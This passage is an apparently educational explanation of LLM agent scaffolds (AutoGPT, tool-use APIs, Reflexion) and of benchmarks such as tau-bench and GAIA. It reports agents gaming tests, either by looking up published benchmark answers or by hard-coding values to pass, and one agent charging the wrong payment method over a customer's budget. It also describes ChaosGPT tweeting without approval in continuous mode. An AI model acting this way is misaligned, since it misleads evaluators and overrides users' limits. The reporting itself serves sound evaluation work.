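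In the other task, the imitation model suggested going back to the search page. GPT-4 wrote in its criticism that this was unnecessary because it had already found a matching towel, and opened that product's page. The criticism was more useful here, but GPT-4 was assessing another model's suggestion.

stevenic doubted that the criticism field was needed at all, whereas removing the reasoning field caused problems. His evidence was a night of manual trials, so it is only suggestive. Other designs, such as Reflexion, base the model's criticism on external feedback such as a failed test.

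### How small errors compound

Suppose that each step of a run succeeds with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single uncorrected error ruins the result. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, 20 steps give

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

An agent that is right 19 times out of 20 would fail at nearly two-thirds of its 20-step tasks. Now suppose that a check repairs a share r of the errors before they do any damage. The probability of success becomes

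(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

If the check repairs four errors in five, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of getting all 20 steps right is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%. An imperfect check can therefore help a great deal, but it can also do harm. If it still repairs four errors in five but spoils one correct step in a hundred, success per step is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.04 = 0.9805, and the chance of getting all 20 steps right falls to about 67%.

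The simple formula treats steps as independent, but errors tend to cluster in hard tasks, so it underestimates the average success rate. If half of all tasks have a success rate of 99% per step and the other half 91%, the average per step is still 95%, but about 48% of 20-step runs succeed instead of 36%. Many errors are also harmless, such as a badly worded search that the agent repeats.

Dependence is a bigger problem for the repair rate when the model checks its own work, because the misunderstanding that caused an error can also keep the model from noticing it. A model that catches four in five of other people's mistakes may catch far fewer of its own. Feedback from a shop's website or a person doesn't come from the same misunderstanding, so it can reveal errors the model misses.

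### Approval, continuous mode and ChaosGPT

By default, AutoGPT shows the user each command's name and arguments and waits for a reply before running it. The user can type "y" to approve the command, "n" to end the program, or a comment. A comment cancels the command and goes to the model as feedback, so a user who sees a search for gaming laptops can write that the laptop is for office work. Typing "y -5" approves five commands, including four the user has not yet seen.

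In continuous mode, the program runs commands without waiting for the user's approval. Significant Gravitas advised against using this mode and warned that the program might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". A user can set a maximum number of rounds or press Ctrl+C to stop the process. Otherwise, the run ends only when the model issues the command to finish.

Other versions of the loop weakened this control. In LangChain's rewrite of AutoGPT, human input is off by default. If a developer turns it on, the program asks for input only after each command has run. Typing "q" or "stop" should exit the program but never does, because the code adds a line break in front of the user's answer before comparing it with those words.

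ChaosGPT became the best-known example of continuous mode. In April 2023 an anonymous user gave AutoGPT five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control people through manipulation, and attain immortality. The agent researched nuclear weapons and posted hostile tweets about humankind. It came nowhere near any of its goals, because it could do little that was more powerful than searching the web and tweeting. But the scaffold processed those goals like any others, and with approval switched off, it could post the tweets without anyone's consent.

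### From an agent to a platform

A company formed around the project in 2023 and raised $12 million that October. According to AI Engineer's *AutoGPT* (2026), the company's later platform builds agents as workflows, in which blocks connect AI models, outside services, scripts and conditional logic. Users can inspect each step in a visual builder. The developer of such a workflow chooses most of the tasks in advance, whereas the original program left that choice to the model.

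The original program still exists as AutoGPT Classic, but the AutoGPT project no longer provides security support, updates or fixes for it. The user still has to authorise every action.

The company has since given some of the choice back to the model. According to AutoGPT's *What's New* (2026), it introduced "Experts", agents with set roles such as sales or research, on 19 September 2026. On its home page, AutoGPT describes a coordinating agent called Otto that takes a request in ordinary language and passes the work to suitable Experts. Users choose which accounts each Expert can access and set an amount above which spending needs their approval. They can still lay out the steps themselves in the visual builder.

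## Tool-use APIs: the model asks for a call and the developer's program makes it

AutoGPT listed its commands in the prompt, and its program could act only on replies in the right format. Vicuna couldn't produce that format and scored zero on WebShop. With a tool-use API, the model provider's service handles the format and returns the tool's name and arguments in a separate, machine-readable part of the model's reply. Anthropic's *How tool use works* calls this arrangement a contract between the application and the model, under which "the model never runs anything on its own."

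### From plugins to the Responses API

In March 2023, a week before AutoGPT's release, OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT. A plugin's maker published a machine-readable description of a web service, such as a flight search, and the model chose when to use the service. OpenAI's servers made the call and gave the model the result. All of this ran inside ChatGPT, so developers couldn't use it in their own programs. The first GAIA experiments included GPT-4 with plugins. OpenAI closed the feature in April 2024.

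Developers who wanted a model to use tools in their own programs had to extract its requests from ordinary text. OpenAI's *How to build a tool-using agent with LangChain* (2023) prompts GPT-3.5 to write the tool's name after "Action:" and the query after "Action Input:", then extracts both with a regular expression, a pattern for finding text. If the model words either label differently, the program raises an error. If "Final Answer:" appears anywhere in the reply, the program ends the run, even if the reply also requests a search. The developer also has to set the API to stop the reply at "Observation:", because the model might otherwise write the search result itself.

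OpenAI released function calling in June 2023, with versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to use it. In November it added the Assistants API, which stored each conversation in a *thread* and ran the model on it in the background. OpenAI's *Assistants API beta deprecation* (2025) described that API as an early approach to agents, from before reasoning models. Its replacement, the Responses API, accepts a list of input items and returns a list of output items, which can be messages or tool calls.

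Claude's API started similarly in 2023, taking in text and returning text, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026). Anthropic added features over the years, including tools, but each request still produced one model turn, and the developer's program then determined what happened next.

OpenAI has retired several of its interfaces. OpenAI's *Changelog* and its OpenAI deprecation schedule give most of the later dates:

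| OpenAI interface | Introduced | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins | March 2023 | Closed in April 2024 |
| Function calling in the Chat Completions API | June 2023 | Available, but not with GPT-6 Astra |
| Assistants API | November 2023 | Shut down on 26 August 2026 |
| Responses API | March 2025 | Current |
| Agent Builder, a visual editor for workflows | October 2025 | Shutdown date of 30 November 2026 |
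| Agents API | September 2026 | Public beta |

Function calling connects a model to one developer's program, but a tool written for that program won't necessarily work in another. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, in November 2024 to solve this. A service that supports MCP runs a server that lists the names, descriptions and arguments of its tools and carries out the calls it receives. With MCP, connecting five applications to 20 services takes five clients and 20 servers instead of 100 separate connectors. The application copies the server's list into its request to the model, so MCP works alongside function calling.

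### One exchange for the laptops

Suppose a developer wants a model to find three office laptops under $900 and save a report. The developer first defines a search tool, here in the format that OpenAI's *Function calling* sets out for the Responses API:

```
{
    "type": "function",
    "name": "search_laptops",
    "description": "Search the shop's current stock. Prices are in US dollars, before tax.",
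    "parameters": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
            "max_price": {"type": "number"},
            "use": {"type": "string", "enum": ["office", "gaming"]}
        },
        "required": ["max_price", "use"],
        "additionalProperties": false
    },
    "strict": true
}
```

The description is there to help the model decide when to use the tool. The part under "parameters" is a schema, a formal statement of which arguments the tool takes and what type each must be. The model never receives the code that performs the search. The developer sends this definition along with the user's objective, and the model replies with a call:

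```
{
    "type": "function_call",
    "call_id": "call_17",
    "name": "search_laptops",
    "arguments": "{\"max_price\": 900, \"use\": \"office\"}"
}
```

Nothing has happened in the shop yet. The developer's program looks up the name in its own list of functions, reads the arguments and checks them, for instance by confirming that the price limit matches the user's budget. A person or a rule can also refuse the call at this point. If the call passes, the program runs the search and puts the result in another item:

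```
{
    "type": "function_call_output",
    "call_id": "call_17",
    "output": "[{\"name\": \"A\", \"price\": 849}, {\"name\": \"C\", \"price\": 799}, {\"name\": \"D\", \"price\": 879}]"
}
```

The matching *call_id* links the result to its call, since one reply can contain several calls. The program then sends a new request with the tool definitions, the objective, the call and the result. The model can now compare the laptops and call a second tool, *save_report*, with the finished text. The program writes the file and reports success or an error, and the model tells the user where the report is.

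The model's only information about a call's result is what the program returns. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent* uses a thermometer tool that always returns 25, with no thermometer attached, and the model reported a temperature of 25°C. When a heating tool ran but returned an empty result, the model wrote that it had no access to external tools. A *save_report* function that returns "saved" without checking the disk would again allow the false success that scaffolds are supposed to prevent.

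### The loop that makes it an agent

The exchange above needed two tool calls, but a developer can't know in advance how many a task will take. A short loop handles any number:

```
history = [objective]
repeat at most 20 times:
    reply   = model(history, tools)
    history = history + reply
    if reply contains no tool calls:
        return reply
    for each call in reply:
        result  = check_and_run(call)
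        history = history + result
return "stopped at the limit"
```

This is the ReAct loop with structured calls in place of text commands. It treats every reply without a tool call as the end of the task, which isn't always right. In Anthropic's API, the *stop_reason* field records why the model stopped. The value "end_turn" means it finished its reply, "max_tokens" means it reached its output limit, perhaps halfway through the report, and "refusal" means it declined. A well-written program handles these cases separately. Even "end_turn" shows only that the model stopped requesting tools, so the program still has to check that the file exists.

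### Valid calls and correct calls

Providers have made calls easier to parse partly through training. OpenAI inserts tool definitions into the prompt in a syntax the model has learned, so each definition takes up space in the context window and costs money. Anthropic publishes its own definitions for common tools, such as a shell and a text editor, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful trajectories that use them. It says Claude calls these tools more reliably than equivalents that developers define themselves.

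Training alone didn't remove every formatting error. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* announced the strict mode that appears in the laptop definition. On OpenAI's test of complex schemas, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had followed the schema less than 40% of the time. According to the software company Newtuple, training raised the score to 93% for a new version of GPT-4o, and constraining the output raised it to 100%. Errors compound over a long run, as they do across AutoGPT's steps, so at 93% per call and with no retries, only about 23% of 20-call runs would be free of invalid calls.

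Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes the same technique for Claude, which works on one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, software works out the set A of tokens that could still lead to valid output. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

p′(v) = p(v) / Σ_{u∈A} p(u), for each token v in A

Suppose the model has written *"max_price":* and gives a probability of 60% to 900, 20% to 800 and 20% to a quotation mark, which would begin the text "nine hundred". The schema requires a number, which rules out the quotation mark and raises the other probabilities to 75% and 25%. The correct price, 900, is still three times as likely as the wrong one, because the schema contains no information about the user's budget.

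Anthropic illustrates strict mode with a booking tool that takes a whole number of passengers. Without strict mode, Claude might send "two" or "2" as text. Strict mode guarantees a whole number, but a call for three passengers would also pass, so Anthropic slightly overstates the guarantee when it says the call will always contain the number 2.

Models also fill in arguments that nobody gave them. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* warns that if a user asks only "What's the weather?", the model may request the weather for New York. Anthropic's Opus models are much more likely than its Sonnet models to ask for the missing city. In the Educated Guesswork demonstration, a small Mistral model requested the temperature in the "living room" although the user had named no room, but on other runs it asked which room the user meant. It also requested a call to the heating tool without the required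 room argument, an error strict mode would have prevented.

Strict mode might even encourage guessing. OpenAI's version requires the developer to mark every argument as required, so a model making the call has to supply a value for each one. The developer can avoid this by allowing *null*, an explicit empty value. Where possible, it's better to remove the argument. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in values the program already has. The laptop program has the budget, so the developer can drop *max_price* from the definition and have the program apply the $900 limit, which prevents the model from getting the budget wrong in a call.

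### How the API compares with BabyAGI and AutoGPT

| | BabyAGI, first version | AutoGPT, 2023 | Basic tool-use API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the next task | The model writes and orders a task list, and code takes the first item | The model, in each reply | The developer, or the model if the developer adds a loop |
| Where state is kept | A task list and a store of results in the program | Message history, a memory store and files | Wherever the developer's program keeps it |
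| Who runs the action | Nobody; another model call writes a result | AutoGPT's program, after the user's approval by default | The developer's program |
| What ends the run | A limit on rounds, or the user | The model's finish command, a limit or the user | Each request ends after one reply; the developer's code ends the loop |

A developer can control how much the model decides. By default, the model chooses whether to call a tool and which one. The developer can use the *tool_choice* parameter to require a call, force a particular function or forbid calls. For example, a developer could fix the order of tasks by forcing *search_laptops* and then *save_report*, or let the model choose which tools to call and when.

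The table compares two programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, with an interface that both could use. Each of AutoGPT's 20 or so commands could become a function definition, and the model would then return its commands through the API, while the goals, memory store and approval step stayed in the scaffold. BabyAGI could receive its reordered task list through a schema, which would make the list easier to read but wouldn't restore tasks that the model had left out.

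In most current scaffolds, the model requests tool calls through an API and the scaffold makes them. *The August 2026 Deprecation Wave* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex CLI has communicated with its models only through the Responses API since February 2026. Codex runs the loop, applies the permission rules and manages the history, while the API carries the model's requests. Because such a scaffold depends on the API, it is more useful to ask how much of the scaffold a developer should write than which of the two is better.

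### Parts of the loop that providers now run

A provider can run the tool itself. Anthropic's servers run web searches and code for Claude. One request may lead to several searches before the developer gets a reply, because the model reads each set of results and chooses whether to search again. If this loop reaches its limit on rounds, Anthropic returns a reply that marks the turn as paused. A developer who treats that reply as the final answer will end the laptop search too soon.

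Providers can also store the conversation, although OpenAI has changed how much else it handles. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* replaces threads with *conversations*, which can hold tool calls and results as well as messages, but leaves the tool loop, retries and trimming of history to the developer's code. The guide also tells developers to move each assistant's settings into a stored "prompt". OpenAI has since deprecated those prompts too, with a shutdown date of 30 November 2026, so anyone who followed the guide closely had to migrate twice. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice* said one advantage of moving everything into your own code is that OpenAI can't retire it.

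Some models can also write code that makes the calls, a feature OpenAI added to the Responses API in July 2026. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a system in which the model writes a JavaScript program and OpenAI runs it in an isolated environment with no direct network access. When the program calls one of the developer's functions, it pauses until the developer's software returns the result. In the laptop example, the program could request 40 prices at once, discard those over $900 and return the three best matches. The model would receive three results instead of 40, which saves space in its context window.

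The saving makes errors easier to miss, because the model no longer reads each result before the next step. If one shop lists prices in euros and the code treats them as dollars, the model may never see the mistake. OpenAI recommends ordinary calls when each result should affect the next decision, and for actions that change something or need approval. It tells developers to check permissions on every call, including calls from generated code.

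Agent kits supply the loop as ready-made code. OpenAI released its Agents SDK in March 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK gives developers the machinery behind Claude Code. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026), frameworks that work with any model often leave some of the best models' abilities unused, while a provider's own kit fits its models more closely but often lets developers see less of the scaffold.

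With a hosted agent, the provider runs the scaffold as well as the model. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced a service that runs the Codex scaffold on OpenAI's servers, including compaction and sub-agents, which are separate model runs that take on parts of a task. The developer supplies the task, the tools and a place to run code. Anthropic offers a similar service called Claude Managed Agents. In both services, the provider can run the loop while the tools run elsewhere. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes sandboxes on a customer's own infrastructure, and under the Agents API a developer's program still handles its own functions.

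Anthropic's main argument for hosting scaffolds is that they go out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush its work as its context window filled up, so Anthropic added context resets to its scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem, so the resets became useless. A developer who had written the same fix would have needed to notice this and remove it. This is a good reason to keep testing a scaffold, but it doesn't show that the provider, rather than the developer, has to maintain it.

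There is less evidence that hosting makes agents more reliable. OpenAI quotes a customer, Ciridae, whose evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 with the Agents API. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't describe the tasks or say whether the model also changed, so we can't attribute the gain to the hosted loop. Anthropic's figures are about speed. Its design cut the typical wait for the first piece of output by about 60%, because the model can start before its sandbox is ready.

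Hosting changes most of the API's entries in the comparison table. The provider now keeps the state, runs many of the actions and operates the loop that ends the run. Since October 2026, developers have also been able to let an agent in the Agents API schedule its own follow-up tasks, which is closer to BabyAGI than to a single function call. Because the service stores state, as of late 2026 it doesn't support OpenAI's Zero Data Retention option, even if the customer runs the sandbox, so customers who require that option can't use it.

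### Measuring tool use

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), from the University of California, Berkeley, began with a narrow test of whether a model makes the right call. It gives the model a request and some function definitions, then compares the model's call with acceptable answers. It parses the call to check the function's name and each argument without running anything. This catches errors such as a call for "gaming" laptops when the user wanted one for the office. The test also includes requests that none of the functions can handle, where the model should make no call.

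Later versions of BFCL added conversations with several steps and, in version 4, web search and memory. These tests are closer to an agent's work, but their results are harder to compare. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, point out that BFCL V4 fixes the web search interface, but the pages it returns can change. Two models tested a month apart may therefore receive different evidence. Zhu and colleagues add that the software around the model also affects the score, because one program may reject a malformed call that another repairs or retries.

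τ-bench measures whether a whole conversation ends in the right result. Shunyu Yao, the first author of the ReAct paper, and three colleagues published it in 2024. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has to help while following a written policy, for example on which orders it may cancel. The agent can look up and change records through tools. At the end, the test compares the database with the state it should be in, so a polite conversation that refunds the wrong order counts as a failure.

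The same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, so τ-bench also reports pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. It's the opposite of the more common pass@k, which requires only one success in k attempts. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that succeeds in three of four attempts has a pass^1 of 75%. The four attempts form six pairs, and three of those pairs contain only successes, so its pass^2 is 50%.

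Two agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k scores. Suppose the first has a 75% chance of succeeding on every task. Its pass^4 is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. If the second always succeeds on half the tasks and has a 50% chance on the rest, its pass^4 is (1 + 0.5⁴)/2, or about 53%. A business would probably prefer the second agent, because it could give that agent the tasks it always completes and leave the rest to people.

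In the original experiments, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts on the retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

Scores rose quickly on τ²-bench, a 2025 successor that added tasks in technical support for phone customers. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 98% of the phone-support tasks, 86% of the retail tasks and 70% of the airline tasks. These are averages over single attempts, so they don't determine pass^8, the chance that the agent solves the same task in all eight attempts. A 98% average puts pass^8 between 85% and 98%, but a 70% average allows anything from 6%, if the agent has the same 70% chance on every task, to 70%, if it always solves the same tasks and always fails the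 others.

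## GAIA: autonomous scaffolds and tool access tested on the same questions

τ-bench gives every agent the same tools and the same policy to follow. GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, fixes only the questions and their answers, so each system can use whatever tools it has. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, used it to compare GPT-4 alone, GPT-4 with ChatGPT plugins, and AutoGPT running on GPT-4.

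GAIA has 466 questions, each with one short correct answer. One asks for the enrolment in a clinical trial on acne patients, as listed on a US government website (the answer is 90). A harder one starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent has to identify the smaller figure, find that person's astronaut group, name the member who spent the least time in space, and give that time in minutes (the answer is "White; 5876"). A program compares only the agent's final answer with the correct one, so the right number of minutes with the wrong astronaut scores zero.

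The questions fall into three levels, based on how many steps and tools the question writers needed:

| Level | Questions | Rough definition | Human score | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | At most one tool and five steps | 93.9% | 6.8 minutes |
| 2 | 245 | Five to ten steps, several tools | 91.8% | 10.5 minutes |
| 3 | 75 | Any number of steps and tools | 87.3% | 17.7 minutes |

The definitions are loose. The acne question is at Level 1, although its writer recorded eight steps.

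The overall human score is 92%, but it comes from the same people who checked the questions. Two annotators tried each new question, and a question counted as valid only if at least one of them reached the writer's answer. The score covers only valid questions, so it leaves out any that both annotators failed.

### GPT-4, plugins and AutoGPT in 2023

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Time per Level 1 question |
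|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 11 seconds |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 14 seconds |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 minutes |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 39 seconds |

GPT-4 with plugins correctly answered about 68 of the 466 questions, AutoGPT answered 22, and GPT-4 alone answered about 20. AutoGPT did somewhat better than plain GPT-4 at Level 1, but it answered only one of the 245 questions at Level 2, where GPT-4 without tools answered about six. It also took longer than the human annotators at both levels. Mialon and colleagues suspected that AutoGPT's prompt or its settings for GPT-4 caused the poor results. Unfamiliarity with the program probably doesn't explain them, since one of the researchers, Craig Swift, worked at AutoGPT.

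The plugin score is an upper estimate. At the time, ChatGPT users had to choose between a mode that could run code and read files and a set of up to three plugins. Mialon and colleagues made this choice for each question by guessing which abilities it would need, and they call the result an "oracle" estimate. They therefore made some of the agent's decisions for it, such as turning on the file-reading mode for a spreadsheet question. AutoGPT had to choose from all its commands by itself.

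GPT-4 with plugins still chose some of its own steps. One question asked for the colour of the object that hides James Bond at the end of *Goldfinger*. GPT-4 searched for the object, read a page, searched again for the parachute's colour, and correctly answered "orange, white". This was a short ReAct-style loop inside ChatGPT. The experiment therefore compared a short loop whose tools a person had picked with a long loop that had about 20 commands. It can't separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of the tools.

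The result does support the narrower conclusion that suitable tools helped GPT-4 a lot, though hand-picking them makes the size of the gain uncertain. It also supports the conclusion that GPT-4 did barely better when it chose all its tools and steps in AutoGPT's scaffold than it did alone.

### Two scaffolds and their costs

Two years later, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran GAIA's 165 public validation questions with many newer models in two scaffolds. Open Deep Research, from Hugging Face, is built for research on the web. The HAL Generalist Agent is meant for any task. It makes a new plan every four steps, can take up to 200 steps, and has tools for searching, browsing, running code, editing files and examining images. The table shows accuracy and the total cost of all the questions for every model that ran in both:

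| Model | Open Deep Research | HAL Generalist Agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3%, $109.88 | 49.7%, $74.19 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 47.9%, $80.80 | 58.2%, $73.26 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 55.8%, $184.87 | 54.5%, $59.39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.0%, $415.15 | 56.4%, $130.68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 35.8%, $113.65 | 64.2%, $122.49 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.6%, $1,686.07 | 30.3%, $272.76 |
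| DeepSeek V3 | 28.5%, $76.64 | 36.4%, $29.27 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 24.9%, $143.08 | 30.3%, $73.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4%, $18.82 | 32.7%, $7.80 |

The scaffold's effect on accuracy depended on the model. GPT-4.1 answered 83 questions correctly in one scaffold and 82 in the other, but the second run cost a third less. With the same switch, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high reasoning gained 28 points and Claude Opus 4 lost 27. Someone who tested only GPT-4.1 might wrongly conclude that the scaffold affects only cost.

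Most of these figures come from single runs, because repeating them would have cost too much. The 28-point gaps are too large to be sampling noise on 165 questions, but they may have causes other than the design of the loop. In the generalist scaffold, Claude Opus 4 scored 30.3% with reasoning off and 64.8% with it on. Across the whole project, more reasoning failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, so a jump that large could be partly due to a technical fault. Kapoor and colleagues warn that an agent can fail silently when it hits a provider's rate limit, and that the failure is then scored as a wrong answer.

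GAIA was one of nine benchmarks in the project, which also covered coding, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total. For each benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues drew a Pareto frontier, which connects the agents whose accuracy no cheaper agent or mix of agents can match. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks.

### What the logs contained

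An agent that declines to answer and one that gives away a user's credit card number both score zero. Kapoor and colleagues therefore had a language model search the trajectories from four of the other benchmarks for specified kinds of behaviour. People checked 116 of the flagged runs and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags, depending on the benchmark. The researchers did not measure how much the search missed.

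On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, some agents searched for the benchmark instead of doing the task. In eight cases, an agent found the correct answer in a published copy of the benchmark or a paper about it, although some of these agents didn't use it. Other agents wrote plausible values directly into their code to pass a test. On τ-bench's airline tasks, one agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000.

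Agents succeeded more often in runs where they checked their results or recovered from errors. On AssistantBench, agents succeeded in 77% of runs where they confirmed a result with a second source, compared with 55% of other runs. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, they succeeded in 29% of runs where they failed to find a file and then located it with a new search, compared with 10% of other runs. These are correlations, and an easier task may give an agent more opportunity to check its work.

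The logs also showed faults in the tests. On three benchmarks, at least 40% of failed runs had hit an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing software package. One scaffold in τ-bench's official code included real test questions among the examples in its prompt. Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold before they found the leak and discarded the results.

### Three scaffolds and five models in 2026

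GAIA scores kept rising. Every system had scored zero at Level 3 in 2023, but *GAIA Benchmark*, the leaderboard's results page, lists Claude Opus 4 with high reasoning at 42% on those questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 later reached 70.9% overall in the generalist scaffold, according to the leaderboard's page *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)*. By mid-2026 the best result listed by Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmarks, was 92.36%, about the same as the human annotators. Several of the leading entries there combine models from different companies in one scaffold, so it's impossible to tell from their scores how much the scaffold contributed.

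Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tried to isolate that contribution by running the same five models in three scaffolds. The first was a standard ReAct loop. The other two add structure to it:

- In *planner-actor-rater*, one model call writes a short plan without using tools, a second carries it out with tools, and a third judges the answer. If the rater rejects the answer, it gives a reason and the planner revises the plan.
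- In *planner-then-executor*, the model writes one detailed plan without tools. A fresh prompt then gives the plan to the same model, which carries it out with tools.

The second design resembles BabyCatAGI, which also made its task list only once. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from Level 2, with three attempts at each. He published four predictions before collecting the data:

| Prediction | Starace's conclusion |
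|---|---|
| For at least one model, the best and worst scaffolds differ by 10 points or more at Level 1 | Supported |
| The most capable models depend less on the scaffold | Rejected |
| Planner-actor-rater beats ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1 | Supported only for Anthropic's models |
| Planner-then-executor has a particular advantage on questions with files | Rejected |

The accuracy figures below leave out 314 attempts that ended in a software fault described later:

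| Model | Level | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 45.9% | 48.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 66.0% | 78.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 83.0% | 80.7% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 78.6% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 81.1% | 84.3% | 84.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
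| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Haiku's 25-point gap at Level 1 settles the first prediction. The second held at Level 1, where the gap fell to 13 points for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, Anthropic's most capable model in the test. But at Level 2, Opus had the largest gap of all, 28 points, because both structured scaffolds did far better than ReAct.

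To test whether scaffold effects really differ between models, Starace fitted a regression for the probability p that an attempt succeeds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + scaffold + model + level + (scaffold × model) + u

Here α is a constant and u is the difficulty of the individual question. The product term lets a scaffold help one model more than another, and the regression fits the data much better with it than without it (p < 0.0001). It is less certain that Opus gained the *most*, because on the scale of this regression Sonnet's gain from planner-actor-rater was almost identical.

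### How much of the gain came from structure?

The 314 missing attempts all involved Anthropic's models in the two structured scaffolds. Anthropic's web-fetching tool had returned an error code that the surrounding software couldn't handle. Counting these attempts as failures cuts Opus's gain from planner-actor-rater at Level 2 from 28 points to 14. Leaving them out probably overstates the structured scaffolds' performance. The fault appeared after compaction had removed earlier web addresses from the context, so it would have affected long runs most often, and long runs tend to be on hard questions. The true gain is probably between the two figures.

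A bigger problem is that the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct ran with a browser that the model had to operate page by page, while the structured scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools, as Starace acknowledges. Opus and Sonnet scored about the same in both structured scaffolds and much lower in ReAct at Level 2. Better search could produce this pattern even if planning had no effect.

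The two structured scaffolds had identical tools, so the comparison between them is cleaner. It shows a clear difference for only two models, in opposite directions. Haiku scored about half as much at both levels with a fixed plan as with one it could revise, while Gemini scored 11 points higher at Level 2 with the fixed plan. This is the closest GAIA comes to testing BabyAGI's idea of a written task list, and the list's value depended on which model wrote and followed it.

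For questions with files, Starace compared two gains:

D = (gain from planner-then-executor over ReAct on file questions) − (the same gain on other questions)

A positive D would support the prediction. With the faulty attempts left out, none of the ten combinations of model and level clearly supported it, and four clearly contradicted it. However, only 16 questions had suitable files. Gemini and GPT-5.5 had already answered all the Level 2 file questions with ReAct, so they could improve only on the others, which made D negative. Starace concludes that a fair test needs more file questions, at a difficulty where the models can still improve.

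At Level 2, ReAct was slower and averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. Part of this difference may again come from the browser, which can need several calls to find what one search returns. When an attempt included a tool error, ReAct still reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% and 51% for the structured scaffolds. Gemini with planner-then-executor was the most accurate combination at Level 2 and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer. Sonnet with planner-actor-rater cost $1.20, or $0.97 without the faulty attempts. Starace calculated these costs from logged usage, so actual bills may differ.

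The questions and answers have been public since 2023, so the models may have learned some of them in training. Starace argues that the scores wouldn't have varied between scaffolds if the models had memorised the answers. That argument is weakest for the strongest models at Level 1, where their scores of around 80% to 85% barely changed between scaffolds. An agent with web search might also find a published answer during the test, as some agents did on AssistantBench.

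Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to control costs, although his published plan called for it to be on. A model that reasons before its first tool call can do some of a separate planner's work, so the gains from structure might be smaller in normal use. The logs didn't keep any reasoning the models still produced with the mode off, so there is no record of why the structured agents recovered from errors more often.

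## Reflexion: written lessons carried from one attempt to the next

In the planner-actor-rater scaffold that Starace ran on GAIA, a rejected answer went back to the planner with a reason. Shinn, Berman and colleagues had already built a more general version of this idea in *Reflexion* (2023). Their agent attempts a task, finds out whether it succeeded and, if it failed, writes a note about what went wrong. The note goes into the prompt for the next attempt. The model's weights never change, so everything the agent learns is text that a person can read. AutoGPT's model fills in its criticism field before the command runs, whereas a Reflexion agent writes its note after a complete attempt has received a score.

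The scaffold has three parts. An actor, which can be a ReAct agent, attempts the task. An evaluator scores the attempt, using ordinary code, an answer key or another model call. A reflection step then turns the score and the trajectory into a note:

```
notes = []
repeat up to a limit:
    trajectory = act(task, notes)
    score      = evaluate(trajectory)
    if score = success:
        return trajectory
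    note  = reflect(trajectory, score, notes)
    notes = most recent entries of (notes + note)
```

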